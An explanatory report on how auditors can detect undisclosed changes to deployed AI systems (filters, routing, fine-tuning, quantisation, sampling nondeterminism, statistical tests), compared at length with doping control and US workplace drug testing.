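# Detecting undisclosed changes to deployed AI models and their settings

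## What can change in a deployed AI system and who is able to notice

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and hardware through which a company offers it to users. Most of these systems are large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Before release, the company and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for abilities, faults and dangers and publish the results. After release, the company, or provider, still controls the system. It can retrain the model, compress it, give it different instructions or send some requests to another model, while users see only the answers. Detecting undisclosed changes means establishing whether the system now in use is still the one described in the published test results. Public documents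 seldom settle this. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of 13 providers, found none whose documentation fully connects a safety evaluation to the system that users reach.

### The path of a request

When a user asks a chat application about a blood test, the question in many systems first goes through a filter, usually a classifier, which is a small AI model that sorts text into permitted and restricted. According to an Anthropic help page, its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 run such checks on every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier flags a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5. The same post announced a retrained classifier that cut these handovers by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Many people with everyday health questions would therefore start getting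 answers from a different model, even though neither model's weights had changed.

The next step is routing, the choice of which model and machine will handle the request. ChatGPT increasingly picks the model itself based on the complexity of the prompt, and two people looking at identical screens may be using different models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*. A provider can change the routing rules, for instance to favour a cheaper model at busy hours. It can also change the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model uses to work through a problem before it replies.

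The software then places a system prompt in front of the user's words. The system prompt contains standing instructions about tone, permitted topics and available tools, and the provider can edit it without retraining the model. Some systems also add documents retrieved by a search.

The assembled text passes through the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes these weights, perhaps to block a newly discovered way around the safety rules. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set beside them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 block of weights, LoRA at rank 8 adds two thin strips with 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the block. The resulting changes can be very small. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues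 (2025) found that 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights of a small open model about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Two other operations on the weights mainly save money. Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, which slightly alters the outputs. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and a provider could then serve the smaller model under the larger one's name.

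From the weights comes a score, the logit, for every token that could follow. The sampling step turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called temperature, then

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent at *T* = 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches 100 per cent. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. The system adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.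 Another filter may then inspect the answer before the user sees any of it.

A system's configuration is everything besides the model's weights that shapes the answer. It can differ between companies that offer the same model, so auditors work with endpoints. An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one named model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not publish. Microsoft's Azure, by default, puts a content filter around OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service lacks.

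### What counts as an undisclosed change

An undisclosed change is a change to a deployed AI system that affects its behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. This closely follows Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update. It includes an unannounced adjustment to a filter, even if the weights stay the same, but excludes replacing the whole model if the provider announces it. Abraham and Bucknall observe that most AI rules apply to a model's weights, whereas many changes are made in the configuration.

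Model names can cause confusion because some refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, while others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. The company disclosed these changes in its release notes, but a customer who never read the notes would have noticed only that the answers were different.

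Four situations call for different detection methods. In one, the provider deliberately makes an authorised change and does not announce it. Chauvin and colleagues list possible motives, including saving money through quantisation, switching to lighter models at peak traffic, and responding to new attacks on the safety rules. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but users cannot check this directly. A borderline case came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits that weakened its help on advanced AI research without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced the notice to one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document published with a model. The card had therefore disclosed the limits, but nobody could have recognised a weakened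 answer by looking at it. After protests, the company agreed to make the limits visible. Deliberate changes tend to leave a record of approvals inside the company.

An insider's unauthorised change may leave no such trail, and managers may know as little about it as the public does. In 2025, xAI blamed rogue employees for two changes to its Grok chatbot's system prompts. Changes can also be accidental. A routing error or a bug in the software that prepares a model for its chips can degrade answers, as happened to Anthropic in 2025, even while every record of the model version remains correct.

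Stealing a copy of the weights differs from the other cases because it does not change the served system. The endpoint gives the same answers as before, so comparing old and new answers cannot reveal the theft. An investigator has to look for the copy itself or for signs of data leaving the provider's machines.

### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, as any customer would. Ordinary users, journalists and most academic researchers have this level of access. Outside evaluators whom a company invites to test a model often get little more, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

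A tester who sees only a system's answers can detect a change that affects every reply, but is much less likely to detect one that affects a small share of traffic. Anthropic estimated that the hidden Fable 5 limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, a tester would need to send roughly 10,000 prompts picked at random from that traffic for a 95 per cent chance of triggering the limits at least once. A tester who asked about infrastructure for training large models might have triggered them on the first attempt, though without necessarily recognising them. The cause of a change is even harder to establish. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports probe results that varied with language, serving context and date, and the variation could not be cleanly attributed to any particular mechanism.

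Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens at temperature 1. For the more likely token in the example above, the log probability is ln 0.73, or about −0.31. The log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens provide 20 numbers where a one-token answer provides a single word, and those numbers can change slightly even when the word stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23 per cent) returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities. Any paying customer can see log probabilities at those endpoints, but even an academic with excellent credentials may not be able to at the others. Providers have a reason to withhold log probabilities, which can help outsiders reconstruct details of a model's size and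 architecture.

Normally, only the provider's staff have access to the weights and logs. An auditor needs the logs as much as the weights, because someone with only the weights can confirm that a stored file is the approved model but can't tell whether it handled particular requests or which system prompt accompanied them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists system logs and records of computing use among the things an auditor may need. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to code, documentation and internal test results.

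The literature uses "grey-box" inconsistently for access that falls between seeing only a model's answers and having its weights. Charnock and colleagues count access to log probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the term to a business that builds its product on another company's model and has its own logs and system prompts, but not the weights. Such a business can rule out its own edits as the cause of a change, but has to ask the provider about other causes.

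Sources also disagree about how much access regulators have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns them grey-box or white-box access (the latter meaning full access to the model's internals), while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a regulator may have the legal power to demand records but not yet have the records on the day of the complaint.

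### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing answers to the same prompt a month apart is not a reliable way to detect a change in a deployed model. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling can produce different answers even if nothing has changed. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, and many testers have relied on it for repeatable results. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other prompts.

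Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. In this format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives an exact total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

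Servers add numbers in varying orders because they handle requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a request is processed alongside different requests each time, and how the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Horace He and colleagues set out this explanation in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises it, the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot choose the batch. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the post that extends the explanation from graphics chips to endpoints on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips. Hardware adds further variation because successive requests may go to different machines.

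Such differences in the last digit matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of the same model. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, and the answers diverged from that word onwards. The researchers tested four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all with greedy decoding. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This amounts to about three problems, since the set has only 30. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was about one point. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic, but customers usually cannot choose the arithmetic.

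Commercial endpoints behave similarly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that divergences were sparse and clustered at a small number of token positions across thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log probability also fluctuated around a steady average. A mismatch between two outputs is therefore weak evidence of a change, and a match is weak evidence against one because a lightly altered model can easily give the same reply to a short question.

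### Testing for a difference

An auditor can compare the pattern of many answers. The starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, is that the endpoint gives every possible reply with the same probability as before. The auditor collects a sample and asks how surprising that sample would be if the null hypothesis were true.

Suppose a model asked to name a colour used to reply "blue" half the time, and an undisclosed fine-tune has raised this to 70 per cent. The auditor asks 20 times and raises an alarm if the number of "blue" replies reaches a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of tests of an unchanged system that raise an alarm, and the power is the share of tests of a changed system that do. Both depend on the threshold.

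| Alarm if "blue" appears at least | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 25% | 89% |
| 13 times | 13% | 77% |
| 14 times | 5.8% | 61% |
| 15 times | 2.1% | 42% |
| 16 times | 0.6% | 24% |

An auditor who sees "blue" exactly 14 times can also report a *p*-value of 0.058, the probability that an unchanged system would produce "blue" at least 14 times. This differs from the probability that the system is unchanged, which also depends on how common changes are.

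Moving the bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Researchers judge a method across all settings of the bar by plotting power against the false-positive rate and measuring the area under the curve, called the ROC AUC ("receiver operating characteristic, area under the curve"). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen test of a changed system scores higher than one of an unchanged system, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The colour test has an ROC AUC of about 0.9, the level Chauvin and colleagues use to define good detection, but with the bar at 14 it misses about two in five changes. More data reduces both errors. If the auditor asks 100 times and sets the bar at 59, the false-positive rate falls to about 4 per cent and the power rises to about 99 per cent.

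Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the pattern of answers has changed, but not why. For example, moving a model to new chips can shift its log probabilities enough to trigger a sensitive test, even if the weights and system prompt are unchanged.

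## How doping control looks for hidden use and how much it misses

Doping control is how sports bodies look for athletes who use banned drugs or methods, such as blood transfusion. Testers face a difficulty like an AI auditor's, because athletes' blood and urine vary for many innocent reasons and athletes who dope try to hide it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules, while national agencies and sports federations do most of the testing. The 2021 edition of the central rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, applies until 31 December 2026. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) replaces it the next day. A new edition of its companion document on how to choose, find and test athletes, WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, takes effect at the same time. The new standard keeps the main features of the current one, including a daily hour when top athletes must be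 available and a minimum of three planned out-of-competition tests a year.

### Finding the athlete

Muscle that an athlete builds with steroids in winter can still help in summer, after the drug has left the body. Agencies therefore test athletes outside competitions and without warning, which requires knowing where the athletes are.

Each agency begins with a written risk assessment, which covers a sport's physical demands, the money at stake and the sport's history of doping. WADA cautions that few positive tests in the past are weak evidence of low risk unless the sport has had effective testing both in and out of competition. Athletes with the highest priority go into the registered testing pool, where they can expect at least three planned out-of-competition tests a year. Those in the individual pool below it can expect at least one.

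Before each quarter, an athlete in the registered pool files an overnight address for every day, a main training location and a competition schedule. The athlete also names one 60-minute slot per day, between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and a place where a doping control officer can find them throughout that hour. Locations have to be precise; the standard gives "running in the Black Forest" as an example of an entry that is too vague. The athlete has to update the filing if plans change.

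An officer who can't find the athlete stays until the hour ends and, as a last resort, telephones in the final five minutes. If the athlete was not there, it counts as a missed test, even if the officer finds them later the same day. A late or inaccurate filing also counts as a failure. Three failures of either kind within 12 months are a rule violation, even without a positive sample. Germany's anti-doping agency recorded 294 such failures in 2025, according to Sport1's *NADA-Bericht* (2026).

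Absence counts against the athlete only during the daily hour, but agencies may test at any time and place. They should attempt at least one out-of-competition test outside the hour, because athletes can plan around a predictable test. Officers normally do not visit between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the agency has valid grounds or the athlete has chosen an hour that starts at 5 a.m.

Agencies pick some athletes at random, which helps to deter doping, but the standard gives priority to targeted tests. Grounds for targeting include a sudden improvement, a coach with a doping history or repeated last-minute changes of address. French figures suggest that targeted tests find doping more often. The *Activity Report* (2026) of AFLD, the French anti-doping agency, records 92 positive findings among 11,159 samples in 2025, or 0.82 per cent. The 47 testing assignments that followed tip-offs and other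 intelligence produced 6 positive findings, plus 5 violations such as refusing a test. The gap is large, although the two rates are not strictly comparable because one assignment can yield several samples.

### From a sample to a violation

The athlete gives urine in front of an officer, divides it between two numbered bottles, A and B, and seals them. The laboratory receives the bottles without the athlete's name. It opens the A bottle and runs a broad screen for banned substances. If something turns up, it runs a more specific confirmation test on another portion of the A sample, usually with mass spectrometry, which identifies a molecule by the masses of its fragments. A confirmed result is called an adverse analytical finding. The athlete may then ask the laboratory to test the B sample, and if that does not confirm the finding, the charge based on it is dropped.

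The Australian runner Peter Bol benefited from this rule. His A sample tested positive in January 2023 for EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. The B sample did not confirm the result, and the Australian authorities lifted his suspension in February. They closed the case in August, after his name had been in the news for months.

Testing a second bottle protects against a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory. It doesn't help if the method gives a wrong result for a natural substance, because the same method will probably give the same wrong result again. It also doesn't help an athlete who swallowed the drug unknowingly, since the drug is in both bottles.

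Testing for testosterone takes extra steps because the body also makes it. Laboratories first measure the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone, epitestosterone. If the ratio is unusually high, they can measure the carbon isotopes in the testosterone, which differ between most synthetic testosterone and the body's own.

Athletes who have a medical reason to take a banned substance can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. AFLD received 283 requests in 2025 but found only 70 admissible. The others were often inadmissible because the substance was not prohibited in the circumstances or because another body was responsible for the athlete. Medical experts granted 83 per cent of the admissible requests and refused the rest at least partly because a reasonable permitted treatment existed.

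Without an exemption, an athlete is responsible for whatever is in their sample, whether or not they meant to take it. Under this principle, called strict liability, agencies do not have to prove intent, which would often be impossible. Intent and carelessness affect the length of the ban. In 2025, France's highest administrative court applied the rule to three athletes who had prescriptions but no exemptions. It held that each had committed a violation and had to receive a sanction, although the degree of fault could reduce it.

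A positive result often does not lead to a sanction. German testers took 16,911 samples in 2025 and found 73 possible violations. According to Sport1, 27 of these involved athletes with medical exemptions, 16 turned out not to be violations, 25 led to sanctions and 5 were still open. Nearly three in five of the possible violations had an acceptable explanation.

### The biological passport

Laboratories can't detect a drug directly if it has left the body or if nobody has developed a test for it. The Athlete Biological Passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, looks for the effects of doping instead. Its blood module tracks measures such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are newly formed red blood cells. A separate steroid module tracks hormones and their breakdown products.

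Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues developed the statistical method, called the adaptive model. Before an athlete's first test, only population data can indicate what is normal for that athlete. According to *Athlete biological passport*, the software adjusts this starting estimate, called the prior, for sex, age, ancestry, type of sport and exposure to altitude. It then combines the prior with each new test result, giving more weight to the athlete's own history and less to population data as results accumulate.

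A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that men in a sport have personal average haemoglobin levels centred on 150 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 8 between men. Each man's readings also vary around his own average, with a standard deviation of 5. After *n* readings with sum *S*, the best estimate of his average is

*m* = (150/8² + *S*/5²) / (1/8² + *n*/5²),

and 99 per cent of his next readings should fall within

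*m* ± 2.58 × √(5² + 1/(1/8² + *n*/5²)).

The first term under the root is his natural variation, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about his average. As an example, we can take his first five readings to be 141, 145, 138, 143 and 143, and ask how the software would treat a reading of 160 at each stage.

| Readings so far | Expected range (g/L) | Would 160 raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
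| None | 126–174 | No |
| 1 | 127–160 | No, but only just |
| 3 | 128–157 | Yes |
| 5 | 129–157 | Yes |

A reading of 160 is ordinary for the population but unusual for this man. If he is clean, the chance that his sixth reading will be at least that high is about 0.07 per cent. The table also shows that however many samples the agency collects, the range cannot become narrower than his natural variation, which here spans about 26 grams per litre. Doping that changes his haemoglobin by less than this can stay inside the range.

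Combining two measures makes the test more sensitive. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* gives the OFF-score as haemoglobin minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of reticulocytes, which are new red blood cells. An athlete who has recently stopped taking EPO may still have a lot of haemoglobin, but the body responds to the surplus by making fewer reticulocytes, which also raises the score. With haemoglobin at 142 and reticulocytes at 1 per cent, the score is 142 − 60 = 82. At 160 and 0.36 per cent, it is 160 − 36 = 124.

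The software flags haemoglobin or OFF-score values outside the 99 per cent range. *The Influence of Training Load* reports more than 30,000 passport blood samples a year. Even if every athlete were clean, a 1 per cent false-positive rate on a single marker would flag about 300 of those samples, so a flag alone cannot justify a charge. One expert reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If doping looks likely, two more experts examine it, and the case proceeds only if all three agree. The athlete can then offer an explanation, such as illness or a stay at altitude, which the experts must consider.

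*Athlete biological passport* reproduces a scale on which results at 99.8 to 99.9 per cent count as practically proven doping. Like a *p*-value, these percentages reflect how rarely a clean athlete would produce such a value, but they are easy to misread as the probability that the athlete doped.

Agencies also use the passport to decide whom to test next, so they can look for the drug itself before it disappears. The passport can also expose swapped samples, because someone else's urine will not fit the athlete's profile. Athletics Africa's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins* reports that a laboratory in Cologne found many such cases in weightlifting in 2017, which led to a covert WADA investigation into athletes who substituted urine during collection.

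### Short detection windows

A test can find a drug only if the sample is taken within the detection window, the period after use when a laboratory can still detect the drug. Small, frequent doses of EPO, known as microdoses, keep this window short. They also cause smaller swings in blood values, and *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* lists insensitivity to microdosing among the passport's weaknesses. Michael Ashenden and colleagues tested this in 2011 by giving ten volunteers microdoses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The volunteers' total haemoglobin rose by roughly a tenth, but the passport software flagged none of them.

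Aaron Hermann and Maciej Henneberg estimated in 2014 that a single random test has about a 2.9 per cent chance of catching an athlete who dopes. For example, if an athlete takes a drug once a week and it remains detectable for 12 hours, a random test has a 7.1 per cent chance (12 hours out of 168) of falling within that window. If the laboratory then finds the drug 40 per cent of the time, the overall chance of detection is about 2.9 per cent.

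At that rate, three independent tests a year would catch about 8 per cent of such athletes, and twelve would catch about 30 per cent. Catching 95 per cent would take about 100 tests. Real tests are not independent random draws, so good tips can raise the chance of detection, and athletes who know the windows can lower it. The estimate also covers only direct detection of the drug, and agencies catch some athletes through their passports or witnesses. Still, passing a handful of tests is weak evidence that an athlete is clean.

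### Stored samples and late discoveries

Agencies can freeze samples and reanalyse them when laboratories have better methods. The standard's storage period is ten years, which is also the current limit for bringing a case. WADA tells agencies to prioritise samples from medallists, record-breakers and athletes with unexpected performances, as well as samples that a new method might help with.

The delay varied widely for samples from the 2008 Olympic Games in Beijing. In 2009 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) retested samples for CERA, a newer form of EPO, and caught five athletes, including the winner of the men's 1,500 metres. But many steroid users were not caught until 2016, when laboratories could test for breakdown products that stay in the body much longer than those they had looked for in 2008. By July 2016 the IOC had reanalysed 1,243 samples from Beijing and the 2012 Games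 in London, and 98 athletes had tested positive.

This is about 8 per cent of the samples, roughly ten times the usual rate of positive tests. Dozens of athletes had therefore passed tests with traces of banned drugs in their urine. The IOC had chosen the samples partly by risk, so the figure is not an estimate of how many Olympians doped.

Detection lag is the time from the start of a change until someone outside the team that made it establishes that it happened. For the athletes caught in 2016, the lag was nearly four years if they had competed in London and nearly eight if they had competed in Beijing, or longer if they had started doping well before the Games. By then, other athletes had missed their medals, the ceremonies and often the income that comes with winning. Reanalysis also works only if someone has kept an untouched sample. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials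 secretly replaced urine that contained banned drugs with clean urine in supposedly tamper-proof bottles. The scheme became public only after the former head of the Moscow laboratory described it to journalists in 2016.

### How many athletes dope

The worldwide rate of adverse findings was 0.78 per cent in 2024, according to AFLD, citing WADA's latest annual figures. In 2023, laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and the rate was 0.80 per cent, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Rates differ widely between countries. India had 260 positives among 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7 per cent, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

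None of these rates measures how many athletes dope, mainly because they leave out everyone the tests missed. One athlete can also account for several findings, some findings have a medical explanation, and agencies deliberately test some athletes more than others.

In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich and colleagues used an anonymous survey to estimate how many athletes dope without being caught. In 2011 they questioned 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of a person whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The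 researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

They could still estimate the overall share who had doped. About one third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should answer yes. If 457 of 1,000 athletes say yes, about 167 of them are answering the birthday question. The other 290 come from the roughly 667 athletes who were asked about doping, which implies that 43.5 per cent of that group doped. The survey's estimates were 43.6 per cent at the World Championships (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 47.9) and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games (52.4 to 61.8). According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of biological tests at these events, respectively, were positive.

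These estimates have drawn serious criticism, including from a member of the original team. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) analysed a second questionnaire that the team had used at both events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This method gave doping estimates of 21.2 per cent for the World Championships and 10.6 per cent for the Pan-Arab Games. Most other surveys of this kind among elite athletes also gave figures between 0 and 25 per cent.

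The second questionnaire also had problems. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so honest athletes should have reported an average of two true statements if nobody doped, and more if anybody did. The averages were 1.80 and 1.95. Athletes must have been undercounting, by accident or on purpose, and the doping estimate depends on how researchers correct for this. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes, about 32 per cent at the World Championships, ignored the instructions and picked a low answer at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, assumed instead that athletes overlooked some true statements when counting in their heads. Under that assumption, the same data implied that at least 36.7 and 39.9 per cent had doped. The two models fitted about equally well across the questionnaires, so the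 counts alone don't show which is right.

A control question about dietary supplements helps somewhat in judging the doping estimates for the Pan-Arab Games. With the corrections used by Petróczi and colleagues, the counting questionnaire implied that 8.6 per cent of athletes took supplements. The 2018 survey's method gave 70.1 per cent, close to the roughly 70 per cent in a review of earlier studies. This is a good reason to distrust the low doping estimate. It supports the high estimate less strongly, because athletes have no reason to lie about supplements.

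Careless answers could also have distorted the 2018 survey. An athlete who taps at random, or who always answers the birthday question, says yes half the time on average, which pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent. But nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer this way to raise a true rate of 20 per cent to the 43.6 per cent estimated for the World Championships. When the researchers allowed for such answers, they got lower bounds of about 30 and 45 per cent for the two competitions surveyed.

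The true figures for 2011 remain uncertain, but even 21.2 per cent at the World Championships is about 40 times the share of positive tests there. The gap at the Pan-Arab Games is less certain, because the confidence interval for the lower estimate extends down to 1.8 per cent. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much the laboratories missed, because the survey covered a whole year, while a test covers only the days or weeks before it.

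Even with a low detection rate, testing may deter some athletes who fear being caught, an effect that counts of positive tests don't measure. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that athletes in high-risk sports, who face the most tests, admitted doping no more often than others. The paper suggests that targeted testing may have reduced the risk, though the same pattern could arise if the risk categories were wrong or if closely watched athletes were less willing to admit doping.

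### False accusations

Doping tests can also wrongly flag clean athletes. The statistician Donald Berry argued in *Nature* in 2008 that anti-doping laboratories had not done or published the studies needed to establish their false-positive rates. His main example was the cyclist Floyd Landis, who lost his 2006 Tour de France title after a positive test for synthetic testosterone. Landis gave eight samples during the race. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean samples, the chance of at least one false alarm in eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. Even with a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among the roughly 126 samples taken during the whole race would be 72 per cent.

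Arne Ljungqvist and two other scientists connected with WADA replied in *Nature* that October. They defended the system on the grounds that its laboratories are accredited and follow common standards. This answers part of the objection, because a laboratory must show that its methods work reliably to be accredited. But accreditation gives an accused athlete no figure for how often a given test flags clean people. Landis's admission in 2010 that he had doped for years does not provide that figure either.

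Later testing figures limit how high the average false-positive rate can be. If the full procedure wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean samples, about 1 per cent would test positive even if nobody doped, but the actual worldwide rate is 0.8 per cent. The average false-positive rate must therefore be lower than in Berry's illustration, although individual tests could have higher rates. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean almost 300 false findings a year at the 2023 volume of testing.

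In contamination cases the laboratory is right about the substance, and the dispute is over how it entered the athlete's body. The tennis player Simona Halep tested positive in 2022 for roxadustat, an anaemia drug. A tribunal banned her for four years over the positive test and irregularities in her biological passport. In March 2024 the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that a contaminated supplement had caused the positive test, cut the ban to nine months and rejected the passport charge. By then she had been out of the sport for about 17 months.

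Another tennis player, Jannik Sinner, tested positive in March 2024 for traces of clostebol, a steroid. An independent tribunal accepted that the drug had come from a spray his physiotherapist had used on a cut finger, and found Sinner not at fault. WADA appealed, then agreed to a three-month ban in 2025. It accepted that he had not meant to cheat, but said athletes are responsible for their staff's negligence.

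Passport cases are harder to judge, since there may be no drug to trace. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of factors other than doping that affect blood values, concluded that the limits set for each athlete are rather robust. But *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* disputes the ban of a medallist who carries an unusual variant of a gene that affects red blood cells. Two of his 43 usable haemoglobin readings fell outside his personal limits, one of them after a legal blood donation. None fell outside the normal range for the population.

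The last point is weaker than it looks, because the passport is designed to find values that are normal for the population but unusual for the individual. The number of readings matters more. With 43 readings and a 99 per cent range, a clean athlete has about a 35 per cent chance of at least one alarm on haemoglobin alone. The case against the accused athlete therefore depends largely on how experts interpret the whole profile, and the false-positive rate of their judgement is much harder to measure than that of a formula.

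## How workplace drug testing works and what carries over from both regimes to AI

The US federal government publishes nearly every step of its workplace drug-testing procedure, including who puts the lids on the bottles. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the scientific rules and certifies laboratories. The Department of Transportation (DOT) applies those rules to lorry drivers, pilots, train crews and others whose mistakes could endanger the public. Its regulation, Part 40 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is on the government's eCFR website. DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017), a proposal to amend Part 40, gave a figure of about 6.3 million tests a year. That is more than 20 times the number of samples that anti-doping laboratories analysed in 2023.

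### Selecting workers and collecting samples

Transport employers test workers before hiring them, after accidents, on suspicion and at random. For random tests, the employer draws names, with every worker equally likely to be picked in each draw. Workers learn of the test only when they have to go to the collection site, and their names then return to the pool. Jackson Lewis' *DOT Random Drug and Alcohol Testing Rates for 2026*, a law firm's summary, lists minimum annual rates of 50 per cent for trucking and transit and 25 per cent for aviation and most railway jobs. The rate is the number of tests as a share of the workforce, so at 50 per cent some workers take two tests in a year and many take none. If an employer meets that rate by drawing an eighth of the workforce each quarter, a worker's chance of getting through the year untested is (7/8)⁴, or 59 per cent.

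Most workers urinate in private, unlike athletes. The collector checks that the sample is close to body temperature, pours at least 30 millilitres into one bottle and 15 into another while the worker watches, and seals both. The worker initials the seals. A form with the same number as the bottles travels with them, and everyone who handles the sample inside the laboratory signs for it. This record is called the chain of custody. If the numbers differ or someone has broken a seal, the laboratory normally has to stop testing the sample.

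The rules forbid DNA tests on the urine, even when a worker insists that it is someone else's. DOT reasons that a worker could hand over another person's urine and then use a DNA test to escape the result. Only the collection record therefore links the sample to the worker.

### Cutoffs and the two drug tests

The laboratory usually starts with an immunoassay, which uses antibodies that bind to molecules of a particular shape. It is cheap and fast, but antibodies can also bind to similar molecules, which is called cross-reaction. The laboratory compares the strength of the signal with a fixed cutoff. Below the cutoff, it reports the sample as negative, even if the urine contains some of the drug. At or above it, the laboratory tests a fresh portion by mass spectrometry and applies a second cutoff. Part 40 sets these levels, in nanograms per millilitre:

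| Drug | Urine, first test | Urine, confirmation | Oral fluid, first test | Oral fluid, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 50 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Cocaine | 150 | 100 | 15 | 8 |
| Amphetamine or methamphetamine | 500 | 250 | 50 | 25 |
| Codeine or morphine | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 15 |

The confirmation cutoff is often lower because an immunoassay can respond to several related molecules, while mass spectrometry measures one. A laboratory that uses a more specific method for its first urine test for cannabis has to apply the cutoff of 15 at both stages. A sample that reads 40 on an immunoassay but contains 20 of the specific breakdown product would therefore pass at a laboratory that screens by immunoassay and test positive at one that screens with the more specific method.

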